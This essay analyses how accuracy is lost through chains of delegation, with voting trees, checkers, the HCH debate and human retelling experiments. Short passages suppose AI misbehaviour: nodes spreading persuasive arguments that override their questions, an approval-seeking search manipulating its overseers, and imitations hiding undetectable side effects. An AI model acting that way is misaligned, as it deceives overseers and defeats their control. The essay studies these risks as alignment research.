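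*Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, a 2026 review of jury theorems, reports Krishna Ladha's 1992 result that diversity, in the form of negative dependence between groups, can raise the accuracy of a majority even when some voters are poorly informed. Another option is to give one node more time instead of adding voters. Anchan and Sen find that, for the same budget, a large enough number of parallel answers beats one agent thinking longer if ρε is below the error that remains after unlimited thought. If the copies share a strong bias, longer thinking by one agent may be a better use of the budget.

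### Trees of votes

A tree can also collect votes on a single question. The leaves all judge the same claim, each parent takes the majority of its children's verdicts, and the root reports the final majority. This saves the root from reading every answer, but it loses information.

Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, compared a flat vote of nine with a nested vote, in which three groups of three vote and their verdicts go to a second vote. If each voter errs with probability x, and H₃(x) and H₉(x) are the error rates of majority votes of three and nine, the nested vote errs with probability H₃(H₃(x)) and the flat vote with probability H₉(x). When x is 20 per cent, the nested vote errs 3.02 per cent of the time and the flat vote 1.96 per cent. When x is 10 per cent, the rates are 0.23 and 0.09 per cent, so nesting makes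 errors about two and a half times as frequent.

Nesting can do worse than a flat vote because it lets four wrong votes beat five right ones. If two groups contain two wrong votes each and the third contains none, two of the three group verdicts are wrong. Nesting sometimes helps, when five wrong votes are bunched so that they win only one group. But when voters are usually right, four wrong votes are more common than five, so the flat vote is better overall.

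This effect becomes extreme in deeper trees. McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, gives an example in which only 8 of 27 leaves support the verdict that the root returns. In general, 2^d of the 3^d leaves can be enough to determine the root's verdict, which at depth 10 is 1,024 of 59,049, or less than 2 per cent. Such arrangements are unlikely to arise by chance, but someone who could choose which leaves to corrupt could easily exploit them.

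McCaul also calculates how much a weak tendency grows on its way up. If voters are right slightly more often than not, each majority of three multiplies their edge over chance by about 3/2. Ten layers multiply it by 58, whereas a flat vote among the same 59,049 voters multiplies it by 194. If each voter is right 50.1 per cent of the time, the nested vote is right about 56 per cent of the time and the flat vote about 69 per cent. The voting rule matters too. If each group of three needs unanimity and flips a coin when it disagrees, every layer shrinks the edge to three quarters of what it was, and a deep tree ends up close to guessing. (McCaul's own interest is in organisations that react to the results of their earlier decisions, where a weaker response can prevent wild swings. A tree that answers once has no such problem.)

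Krishnamaneni's remedy is for each group to report how many of its members voted yes instead of only its verdict. The root can then add the three counts and recover the flat majority exactly, while reading three messages instead of nine. The same idea would have helped in the transit example, where the root would have learned far more from "B is cheaper over ten years" than it did from "B is cheaper".

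Liu and colleagues study deep trees of votes with correlated errors and unreliable messages. Suppose each message preserves a fraction γ of a voter's edge over chance, and siblings all share one verdict with probability ρ. One layer then multiplies a small edge by

G = γ·(ρ + (1 − ρ)·m),

where m is 1.5 for a majority of three and 1.875 for a majority of five. Their theorem states that if G is 1 or less, a deep enough tree ends up guessing, however good its leaves are. If G is above 1, the accuracy settles at a fixed level that doesn't depend on the leaves, as long as they are better than chance.

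For example, with groups of five, ρ = 0.3 and messages that reverse the verdict 5 per cent of the time (so γ = 0.9), G is 1.45. A deep tree is then right about 97.6 per cent of the time, whether its leaves are right 51 per cent or 99.9 per cent of the time. Depth therefore greatly improves accuracy when the leaves are weak, but reduces it when they are very good. If ρ rises to 0.9, G falls to 0.98, and accuracy approaches 50 per cent as the tree gets deeper.

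Even above the threshold, a tree may be a poor use of compute. With these values and ρ = 0.3, a small edge grows as the number of leaves to the power 0.23. If a single agent's edge grows faster than that with extra compute, running one stronger agent is better.

When messages are perfect, the theorem predicts that a deep tree becomes completely accurate for any ρ below 1, even 0.99. This seems to conflict with the error floor for a flat vote of correlated voters. The results differ because siblings share failures in the theorem's model, but each group draws its shared failures afresh, so errors still cancel between groups. The paper's formulas for averaging estimates show the same discrepancy. With ρ = 0.2, groups of five and perfect messages, three layers of averaging cut the squared error of 125 estimates to 4.7 per cent of its original value, while averaging all 125 at once cuts it only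 to 20.6 per cent. The same paper proves that no tree can beat the best decision made with all the leaves' answers in one place, so the two formulas must describe leaves with different patterns of error. Copies of one model probably share failures across the whole tree, so the flat vote's floor seems the safer guide for them.

All of these results concern how well a tree can settle one yes-or-no question when its leaves all judge the same claim. Each such tree would be only a small part of a decomposition tree.

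### Checking answers instead of repeating them

Checking is often easier than answering. A checker may spot the line where a proof fails without being able to write a correct proof. In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging fallible evaluators, such as managers who approve or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one evaluator approves it and then a second does too. In what they called a polyarchy, either evaluator can approve it alone.

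Suppose two checkers err independently, and each accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. In series, where both must accept an answer, they let through 81 per cent of right answers and 4 per cent of wrong ones. If acceptance by either is enough, they let through 99 per cent of right answers and 36 per cent of wrong ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

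In a decomposition tree, a rejected answer leaves the parent with a gap. A 31-node tree that needs every answer will almost never be complete if each right answer has only an 81 per cent chance of passing, so the parent has to ask again after a rejection. Rejecting a right answer then takes extra time but does little other harm, so strict checks make sense.

Aksu describes the benefit in terms of odds. If a checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α (not fidelity here), acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

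Λ = β/α.

In the example Λ is 4.5, so each check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. One check raises these to 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent, and a second raises them to 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent. Reaching a very low error therefore takes few checks.

This gives a simple condition for a tree in which every node must be right. Let x be the error that remains in a checked answer. A parent that uses s of them errs about ε + sx of the time before its own answer is checked, and the check divides a small error by about Λ. The error therefore settles when

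x = (ε + sx)/Λ, so x = ε/(Λ − s).

This requires Λ to be greater than the span. With a span of 5, ε = 1 per cent and Λ = 10, the error settles at about 0.2 per cent at any depth. Voting by threes failed at the same ε. With Λ = 4.5, the error would keep growing, although more slowly than without checks, and a second independent check would stop the growth.

Checking also takes much less work than asking every question three times, if the checker doesn't need a tree of its own. When 90 per cent of right answers pass, a question needs about 1.1 attempts. Even if each new attempt repeats everything below it, checking at ten levels multiplies the work by about three, not counting the checks themselves. Asking every question three times multiplies the number of leaves by 59,049.

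These figures assume that the checker can spot an answer that is wrong because of a bad subanswer, and that it does not make the same mistakes as the answerer. A checker that saw only the cost node's question and arithmetic would have approved the ten-year comparison. It would have needed to see the root question to object.

Shared mistakes can make extra checks harmful. Suppose 80 per cent of answers are right, 15 per cent contain ordinary errors that each checker accepts a fifth of the time, and 5 per cent contain a misreading that every checker shares and always accepts. Each checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers. One check raises accuracy among the answers that pass every check from 80 to 90 per cent, and two raise it to 92 per cent. Accuracy then falls to 85 per cent after ten checks and 66 per cent after twenty, because each extra check rejects some right answers but never rejects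 the shared misreading.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol study a method in which several checkers vote on an answer and the model writes a new one if too few approve. They prove that, with well-chosen settings, the failure rate falls exponentially with the amount of computation if some good answer has a higher approval rate than any bad one. That condition fails here, and they add that nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible answers is very large.

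They tested the method on a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini got wrong 62 per cent of the time after a user insisted on a false answer. With six checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, 15.6 per cent of a thousand accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Their formulas had predicted 15.5 per cent or 17.2 per cent, depending on the method. (The paper states that four approvals were required, but the simpler formula gives its printed prediction only with three. With four it gives 3.7 per cent.)

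The simpler formula treats all bad answers as equally convincing. On this problem, it implies that each tenfold reduction in failures adds 3.8 times the price of an unchecked answer. The other formula allows some bad answers to be more convincing than others, and raises that figure to 9.9 times. Watts and Sokol extend both formulas to failure rates of one in a trillion. This extrapolation seems far too optimistic, since a sample of a hundred answers would probably miss a rare bad answer that the checkers find convincing.

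Krishnamaneni's model shows when it is a mistake for a parent that can't check everything to start with the questions on which its nodes disagree. In the model, nine workers normally err 20 per cent of the time, but in 10 per cent of cases they share flawed evidence and err much more often. A verifier that errs 2 per cent of the time can check about a quarter of the cases.

| Worker error with flawed evidence | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
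|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

When the flawed evidence misleads 90 per cent of workers, unanimous votes are wrong 24 per cent of the time, and the best policy is to check them first. Agreement among nodes that read the same source is weak evidence that they are right. The verifier must also be immune to the flaw. When the evidence misleads 80 per cent of workers and the verifier always fails if they share bad evidence, checking every answer raises the overall error from 11.6 to 11.8 per cent.

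## The argument over whether copies of one person avoid the loss

Voting and checking repair errors after nodes have made them. Making every node a copy of the same person might prevent many errors, since the copies share the root's aims. But Williamson wrote, in a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote, that control loss will exist "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant", and that conflicting objectives only add to it.

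### Four factors in fidelity

A subordinate fully carries out an instruction only if she shares its goal, understands it, has enough time for it and knows how to do it. If each of these preserves some fraction of the intention, fidelity is

α = g·m·a·k,

where g stands for shared goals, m for understood messages, a for attention and k for skill. Attention matters at both ends of a handoff, because a hurried superior writes vaguer instructions. Williamson's own explanation of control loss relied on m and a.

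The factors aren't really independent, since a hurried reader also misunderstands more, but the formula helps explain why people disagree so much about copies. Suppose that in one firm all four factors are 0.97, while in another g is 0.90 and the other three are 0.99. After ten handoffs the first firm keeps 30 per cent of the original intention and the second 26 per cent, so they look much alike from outside. If everyone were replaced with people who share the top's goals perfectly, g would be 1 in both, and the first firm would keep 40 per cent and the second 74 per cent. Copies would therefore help a great deal if most control loss in real organisations comes from motives, and only a little if it doesn't.

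Economic theory gives some support to the first view. In many theories of the firm, inefficiency arises because people have different interests, and most of it would disappear if they all wanted the same thing. One participant in the online debate about HCH made this argument even though he was sceptical of HCH. The argument applies to models in which workers slack off, such as Calvo and Wellisz's, but not to every model of the firm. In Radner's model, the managers have no conflicting interests, and the firm still loses time.

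Experience gives some support to the second view. A critic of HCH who has worked in and around several bureaucracies reports that most people there mean well. Government intelligence agencies have much the same purpose as HCH, which is to help someone at the top make decisions, and in his experience they work no better than other bureaucracies. He also worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was trying to claim credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is one person's experience, and the people at those start-ups differed in knowledge and skills, but it suggests that a g close to 1 is not enough.

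A smaller case shows that people with shared goals can still lack information they need to coordinate. Early in the covid pandemic, the members of a group house spent hours each week negotiating which risks they could take, even though they trusted one another. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. The price let everyone judge how much a risk would affect the others, which they could not do from trust alone.

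Copies would face a similar problem when they divide up work. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a scheme in which each copy has a budget and decides how much of it a subquestion may use. The copy has to decide before anyone has looked at the subquestion, and it may badly misjudge its difficulty, however much it wants the right answer.

### What copies do better

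Supporters of HCH don't claim that good intentions are sufficient. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* predicts that long chains of delegation will distort the original aim by default, and Christiano has endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views. But there are several reasons to expect copies to lose less than employees do.

An employee may hide a mistake or exaggerate a result to win promotion, but copies in the tree have no careers to protect, so the one at the cost node gains nothing if the root wrongly believes its answer. The root can also ask another copy to check the work without paying wages, and presumably without offending anyone. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, supervisors exist to prevent slacking, so copies could spend that effort on finding honest mistakes instead.

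Even so, g may not be exactly 1. Copies share their unselfish values, but a copy that wants an easy day wants it for itself. People also tend to play down evidence against an answer they have just given, by reflex, even when they have nothing at stake. Shared values also don't guarantee that a copy will do its task. The critic imagined a tree of copies of himself and concluded that most of them would politely refuse to take part.

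Messages should also be clearer, because the root and a copy share the same idea of what counts as, for example, a serious risk. The root can predict how a copy will read a question by imagining reading it without the background the copy lacks, although people often do this badly.

Preparing copies also takes much less effort than training employees. A firm has to train each employee in its procedures, so the effort grows with the workforce, whereas one person can work out and practise a procedure once before being copied. For a tree of twelve million nodes, a month of preparation comes to about a fifth of a second per node. The person might decide, for instance, that every question about costs must state a time period. That rule would have prevented the error in the transit example, but the person would have had to think of it in advance.

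Other remedies let nodes pass more information to each other. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* suggested that Hugh could pass down the whole chain of questions so far, as in Ought's exercise for readers, and that a copy could report that it had made no progress. Given this chain, the cost node would at least have known that its answer would help to choose a transit system, which people expect to last longer than ten years. In strong HCH, the node could also have asked about the period, but only if it had noticed that the period was in doubt.

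### What a copy doesn't know

A copy has the root's memories only up to the moment of copying, so it would miss a later briefing that mentioned the thirty years. A colleague who attended that briefing might do better at the cost node than a perfect copy who didn't.

The root could send the briefing along with the question. Ought's taxonomy explains that if copies have to state everything in their messages, they can't sort a list of a million elements, because nobody could give the list to the first copy. Passing a pointer to the list solves this. A pointer to the briefing would likewise give every node access to the thirty years.

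Each node still has to read the briefing. If that takes an hour of an eight-hour day, it uses an eighth of all the time in the tree. If each node has only 15 minutes, none can finish it. The reader must also realise that a remark about how long the city will keep the trains matters to a question about maintenance.

Copies of one person have no more time than different people would. Another commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, which differ in who the person is and how long each copy can think. In Ought's thought experiment with 15 minutes and a hundred assistants, the root has nine seconds per assistant to write a question and read the answer. With ten assistants and an eight-hour day, it has 48 minutes for each. Adding more copies at the bottom doesn't change either figure. The root can delegate reading the answers, but then it has to trust a summary,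 and the tree gains another handoff.

Copies of one person also tend to misread an ambiguous question in the same way. Suppose that 70 per cent of analysts would read "compare the total cost" as the cost over ten years, and 30 per cent as the cost over thirty. If the root asks five analysts, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one uses thirty years, and the disagreement reveals the ambiguity. Five copies of one person would probably all choose ten. The copies may be no more likely to be wrong than a single analyst, but their errors are systematic rather than random.

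Copies of one person are more likely than different people to preserve the meaning of a phrase passed unchanged through many handoffs, because they all read it the same way. If ten different people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading the phrase, all ten will read it correctly 35 per cent of the time. Ten copies with the same chance of misreading it will do so 90 per cent of the time, because they are either all right or all wrong. But nodes in a decomposition tree write a new question at each handoff, which can be ambiguous in a new way, so much of the risk of misreading still compounds.

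Copies may also share a weakness for certain arguments. The critic imagined a node far down the tree that ignores its question and replies that the root urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, the node's parent passes it up, and the parent above that does the same. In a firm, somebody on the way up might be unmoved, but an argument that convinces one copy will probably convince the next, and all of them could be sincere. An argument that occurs to one node in a million would occur about twelve times in a tree of twelve million. Nobody knows how often an argument would spread this way, so it is hard to say how much it would reduce fidelity.

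In the extreme case, an answer persuades whoever receives it to return the same answer. A commenter on the original post raised this possibility because HCH's definition requires only that each copy's answers be consistent with the answers it receives. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when chains of questions never end, and added that ruling out a bad one would take work. The definition doesn't have this problem for a finite tree, but persuasive nonsense could still spread through one.

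### Badly divided and badly put questions

The critic argues that bureaucracies fail mainly because good interfaces are scarce. An interface here is a way of dividing a problem so that people can work on the parts separately. He argues that people are bad at finding such divisions unless somebody has already found them, and that anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money.

An engineer who agreed with him gave an example from designing devices that use lasers. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and sometimes the discovery that the team had misunderstood the customer's requirements. Ten people could do this work if they kept explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlapped heavily. The engineer expected that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, because nobody would understand enough of the project.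 A deep tree resembles the team of a hundred. If the person at the laser node doesn't know that the algorithm could change, being a copy of the person at the algorithm node doesn't help.

Some problems do divide well. Someone choosing where to live could send one copy to assess a neighbourhood's safety and another to check its prices. A third copy could combine their reports, and others could compare neighbourhoods two at a time. This works because the person can list the important features beforehand and because the safety of one street hardly affects the price of a house in another city. The disagreement is about how many important questions resemble choosing a home and how many resemble the laser.

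The critic also argued that if the root's question doesn't express what the root wants, nobody below can correct it, because only the root knows what that is. Delegation can't solve this, just as someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who else could. He gave an everyday example from software, where a boss explains the whole problem without dividing it and the programmers still build the wrong thing.

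A defender of HCH replied that the root needn't divide the question. It could forward the question unaltered to many teams, which would try different approaches, criticise one another's work and ask about ambiguities at every step. More than 99 per cent of the tree's effort could go to these safeguards. Each node could also be a hand-picked group of people instead of one person. If the tree still failed, it might report that it couldn't answer rather than give a confident wrong answer. The defender argued that nobody expects HCH to be efficient, and that the problems of bureaucracy would make it inefficient but not necessarily wrong.

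The transit example suggests that each of them is partly right. If the root forwards "Which design is better, A or B?" to twenty teams, none of them can know that the root has thirty years in mind. But one team might reply that B is cheaper over ten years and A over thirty, and the root could then see that its question had left out the time span. So nodes below the root can sometimes expose a badly worded question even though they can't correct it. This works only if at least one team notices the ambiguity, and teams made up of copies of the same person may all overlook it.

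The critic objected that such defences work only if the person thinks to use them. If the answer to every problem with HCH is that the person can do something about it, the person must have a long unwritten list of things to get right, and the critic wanted to see that list before relying on the scheme. Asking HCH to write it would only pass the problem down a level. The defender replied that if anyone could write the full list, the system would have little need for a person. He was fairly confident that a well-chosen group with access to HCH would find the necessary precautions within a couple of weeks.

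Watching the tree at work might not settle this. The critic pointed out that an observer who doesn't know which questions matter can't tell when they are missing from the tree, though he conceded that the same is true of a person thinking alone. An experimenter can partly avoid this difficulty by using problems whose answers only the experimenter knows, but success on these may not carry over to problems that nobody has solved.

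Robustness also takes effort. If it takes 99 per cent of the total, each unit of direct work requires a hundred units overall. That is harmless in an idealised tree, but in an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Christiano said he thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a practical system. The defender answered that the extra effort multiplies only the human time needed for training, and that a trained model wouldn't have to repeat it. Still, he agreed that the comparison with bureaucracies was a more reasonable argument against iterated amplification than against HCH.

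### Good people in a system that nobody understands

In the same exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, raised a different objection, that a system of aligned parts, meaning parts that try to do what people want, may not be aligned as a whole. He based the argument on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. Searle argued that the person doesn't understand Chinese even if the room's replies are perfect. Yudkowsky observed that if the room as a whole does understand Chinese, the person inside still can't make it order the food he likes.

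Christiano described people who live for a single day and route messages to one another while nobody understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He compared it to kind people who operate the parts of a computer by hand. Their kindness has no effect on what the program does. Letting them change a symbol whenever they disapprove wouldn't help either, because they don't know what the symbols are for.

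His test case was a person who knows only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day. He asked how any number of copies of this person, each with one day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this method because he thought no everyday metaphor would explain it well enough for someone to use it in a design. The copies might invent it by following a program that none of them understood, but then their good intentions would not influence what the system used it for.

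This weakens the idea that copies secure g even if they lose something in m and k. A node can act on shared goals only when it understands how its answer will be used. The maintenance leaf in the transit tree might have objected if it had known that its figure would help justify cutting safety inspections, but it was asked only to add up a column of numbers, so it couldn't object.

Christiano replied that he didn't assume aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when some process within it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still set off a harmful process. In Yudkowsky's example, the agents run a search for whatever wins the most approval from the people inside the system,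 and the search finds ways to manipulate those people.

Christiano's reply no longer requires the nodes to understand the whole, but it does require whoever combines them to recognise a step that introduces harmful optimisation. That seems feasible for the transit tree, where each node can see why it is adding up costs, but it may not be for a tree used to invent new mathematics. Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can break down cognitive work, which the critic and the defender also disagreed about. He wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

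### The limits of one person's skill

Between copies, k is 1 in the sense that no subordinate is less able than the superior. But copies don't add any skill the original lacks, so a tree of them can't pass hard problems to specialists as Garicano's firms do. If a business owner needs a contract, a lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants, while a tree of the owner's copies knows what the owner wants but lacks the lawyer's knowledge of the law.

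One defence of HCH is that enough time can make up for limited skill. It rests on a guess that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and on an assumption that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress a hundred times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. A tree with a span of 5 and one day per node provides that much thinking time at a depth of only 17.

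All of these numbers are guesses. Two billion years of one person's thought also differs from 730 billion separate days, because the person remembers what they learned last year, while each copy starts from the same point and can use only what others have written down. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would do good things, but he doubted that a system of people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel. The limit was one day because Christiano's method needed many examples of people at work, and collecting them would be impractical if each took a month.

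Yudkowsky also gave an example from the board game Go. Suppose a neural network plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Training a second network to reproduce the results of long runs, and then running the second network for longer, won't get past that limit unless something outside the network shows which moves win. AlphaGo, the Go program Christiano used as a model for his method, got this information from the result of each game. Christiano agreed that his method can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

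### When the copies aren't exact

Iterated amplification only approximates HCH, so its copies won't be exact. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was the most interesting part of the proposal, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. He wanted to know how quickly this benefit disappears as the imitation gets worse.

The answer depends on the kind of error. A model that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower would probably be safe, but one that no human could distinguish from Christiano might not be, because it could differ in ways humans can't detect. Yudkowsky compared this to a program that solves a Rubik's cube and also makes the computer's memory send out phone signals. A user can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else.

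He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Beating the Go master Shusaku takes less ability than imitating his style well enough to fool a scholar. A model that could closely imitate people would therefore be powerful enough to be dangerous before anyone had used it to build something safe.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. He hoped instead to have a more capable overseer inspect each weaker model's reasoning, and to find the situations where a model would behave badly before anyone used that model. Imperfect models would then make many mistakes without pursuing harmful aims. He considered both tasks hard, and said a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

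For a trained tree, then, g needs to be measured rather than assumed. The losses may also compound over rounds of training. If each round preserved 99 per cent of the person's goals, ten rounds would preserve about 90 per cent.

### How to tell the causes apart

For exact copies, g should be close to 1, and k is 1 between levels, though the person's own limits remain. A shared vocabulary raises m, but missing context keeps it below 1. Being the same person does not raise a, although copies may waste less attention guarding against one another. An experiment could separate these factors by changing one at a time and measuring how much the accuracy of the root's answer improves.

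| Factor | With exact copies | Change that would reveal a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, g | Close to 1 | In a team of different people, reward the final answer instead of each person's own part |
| Messages, m | Higher, but below 1 if context is missing | Give every node the root's question and background, with extra time to read them |
| Attention, a | Much the same | Give every node twice as long |
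| Skill, k | 1 between levels, but no new expertise | Use a more able person at every node |

Experiments in which one person repeatedly recalls the same material are also relevant to m, because they remove differences in vocabulary. None of the four changes would reveal a shared misreading that the background doesn't correct. To find such misreadings, an experimenter could give the same ambiguous question to several copies and to several different people, and check whether the copies' wrong answers agree more often than the other people's.

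The most useful test would compare trees of copies with and without the full background at several depths. If the background raises fidelity almost to 1, the main remaining obstacle to a deep tree is the time needed to read it. If accuracy still falls with depth when every node has the background, ample time and enough skill for its own question, the cause is probably how the nodes divide the problem, as the critic believes.

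## Evidence from people: retelling chains, relay work and firms

Nobody can copy a person, so the test comparing copies with and without the full background will have to be run on machines. Studies of people still provide evidence on parts of the question. Psychologists have passed stories along chains of people and have asked one person to recall the same story repeatedly. Ought has had strangers continue one another's work, and economists have looked for control loss in company data.

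### Stories passed from person to person

Williamson's evidence that people garble messages came from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who published his experiments in 1920 and 1932. Bartlett used a method he called serial reproduction, in which someone reads a passage, gives it back and writes down what they remember. The next person reads that version and does the same. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave Bartlett the idea by suggesting he use Russian Scandal, a parlour game similar to telephone.

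Bartlett reported, in a passage that Williamson quoted, that retelling reversed opinions and conclusions and that names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn recount that one chain of eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl until it was recognisably a cat. Participants were often satisfied and thought they had left out only unimportant things. The cost node in the transit example similarly lost a number (thirty years) without detecting the omission.

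Williamson's model requires a rate of loss, which these examples don't provide. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* comes closer. Eighty students formed 16 chains of five. Each student read two stories once, at normal speed, and then wrote them down from memory. One was Bartlett's favourite, *The War of the Ghosts*, a folk tale that most British readers find very strange. The other was the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a modern legend with a more familiar setting. The researchers counted how many of the roughly 120 details in each original survived, and how many of its 20 or so broader themes (for example, that some men went fishing or hunting).

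Retellings kept an average of 23 per cent of the details and 59 per cent of the themes across the five positions in the chain. If every retelling preserves the same fraction of the version before it, these averages imply the following values of α.

| What has to survive | Average over five retellings | Implied α | Left after ten retellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details | 23% | 0.55 | 0.3% |
| Themes | 59% | 0.83 | 16% |

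The fidelity of these chains therefore depends heavily on what the person at the top needs to know. The chain below a root can be much deeper if only the general idea has to arrive than if a particular number does. The retellings had 48 per cent as many words as the originals but only 23 per cent of the details, so a reader who judged a retelling by its length would have overestimated how much of the original was in it.

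It is harder to say whether α is constant. The first retelling had significantly more details than any later one, while the third, fourth and fifth didn't differ significantly. This is evidence against each handoff removing the same number of details, because the count would then fall as much from the third retelling to the fifth as from the first to the third. A constant α of 0.55 fits better, since it predicts a drop of 38 percentage points from the first to the third and only 12 from the third to the fifth. But a loss that levels off would also fit, and chains of five retellings are too short to distinguish the two.

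The losses should level off somewhat, because some details are easier to remember than others. Suppose half of the details survive each retelling with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2. The first retelling keeps 55 per cent, as before, but ten retellings keep 17 per cent instead of the 0.3 per cent implied by a constant rate, because nearly all the details left by then are memorable ones. A value of α from a short chain can therefore greatly underestimate how much survives a long one. If the detail that matters is a fragile one, however, it is still likely to be lost.

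The study also tested whether care helps. Participants in half of the chains wrote for an imagined police officer, and the rest wrote for a friend. The police-officer chains kept 25 per cent of the details on average, against 20 per cent for the friend chains, which corresponds to raising α from 0.51 to 0.58. The difference had disappeared by the fourth and fifth retellings. The familiar story survived better than the strange one only in the police-officer chains.

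Some things survive much better than details. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* describes an experiment in which people recruited online passed 21 short stories along chains of three. As the paper's subtitle puts it, they retold all levels of surprise with high accuracy, "even independently of facts". Something similar could happen in a question-answering tree if a leaf found a serious safety problem in one of the transit designs. The root might learn that somebody below was alarmed, but not about what. (*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* extends this kind of comparison to a language model.)

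### How far retelling resembles delegation

Bartlett wanted to know how stories change when they move between cultures, not how well organisations communicate. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprinted chapter of his 1932 book, he explained that his chains were meant to show the combined effect of changes made by many different people. Ost and Costall point out in *Misremembering Bartlett* that he chose strange folk tales partly because he expected them to change a lot. His participants worked alone, and he conceded that writing out a story is very different from telling it to listeners. He was also certain that the experimental conditions encouraged people to shorten what they had read.

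Bartlett believed that people take more care in an experiment than usual, so changes in daily life might be even larger than the experiment showed. He also tried a newspaper report of a cricket match on readers who mostly followed the sport keenly, and was surprised to find almost every possible error. But he had written in 1923 that stories are often remarkably persistent within one group, down to their wording. His theory was that people remember by fitting new material into what they already know, so material that fits well should change little. Ost and Costall argue that neither his theory nor his findings support the common view that memory is always unreliable.

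Bartlett took the text away, which is the most important difference between his retelling chains and delegation. A manager can keep the memo and forward it, and a node in a decomposition tree has its parent's question available while it writes its own. These handoffs avoid forgetting, which causes much of the loss in a retelling chain. In the worked example of Williamson's model, a boss with five workers was worth having only if α was above about 0.57. If firms lost as much as the students did, α would be 0.55, and everyone in the example would do better to work alone.

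Retelling chains show that losses can compound among people who are trying to pass a message on accurately. They don't measure the loss when a node turns its parent's question into several new ones, or provide a value of α for a tree.

Retelling chains also give each person only one source, whereas people usually hear a rumour from several. *It happened to a friend of a friend* found that people often attribute a rumour to a credible friend of a friend. In a simulation using the transmission rate from the paper's experiments, this attribution didn't spread when each person heard the rumour from one earlier teller, but it persisted when each heard it from three.

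A short calculation explains why the number of sources matters so much. Suppose a share x of one generation includes the detail, each teller who has it passes it on with probability p, and everyone listens to m tellers. The share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − px)^m.

When x is small, this is about mpx, so the detail can persist only if mp is above 1. This is the same condition as Williamson's αs > 1, with sources in place of subordinates. If p is 0.45, a detail has a 0.03 per cent chance of surviving ten single-file retellings. With two sources it still dies out, but more slowly. With three it settles at about 64 per cent of the population.

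This supports the idea that a second channel can remove the limit on depth, rather than just postpone it. A node in a strict decomposition tree has only one parent, but it would have about three sources if it could also read its grandparent's and great-grandparent's questions. However, redundancy preserves errors as well as facts. In the study, it preserved the claim that the source was a friend of a friend, which was often false.

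### One person recalling the same text

Bartlett also studied repeated reproduction, in which the same person recalls a story several times. This is the closest human evidence to a chain of copies, because every retelling comes from someone with the same vocabulary, interests and habits of thought. Bartlett reported that errors increased over time, but Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, note that he published only sample protocols and no averages.

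Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. In 1913, Philip Ballard had already found the opposite with poetry, which people recalled better on later tests. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced most of the disagreement to the time between tests. In all three experiments in *Reconciling the work of Ballard and Bartlett* (1991), recall improved when the tests took place in a single session. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, then followed Bartlett's procedure closely. They tested people on *The War of the Ghosts* after 15 minutes, a week and, where possible, six months, and found that people forgot and distorted more as time went on.

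Roediger and colleagues compared the two procedures directly in *Bartlett revisited* (2014). They used lists of words all related to one word that isn't on the list, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake" for the missing word "sleep". When Roediger and McDermott first used such lists, people who had just heard 12 words recalled the missing one 40 per cent of the time.

The number of correct words stayed constant when one person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. Under both procedures, people recalled the missing word about as often at the end as at the beginning. False content therefore made up a growing share of what the chains passed on. As an invented example, if a list has eight correct words and an average of 0.4 false ones, about 5 per cent of it is false. If the correct words fall to three, the false share rises to about 12 per cent.

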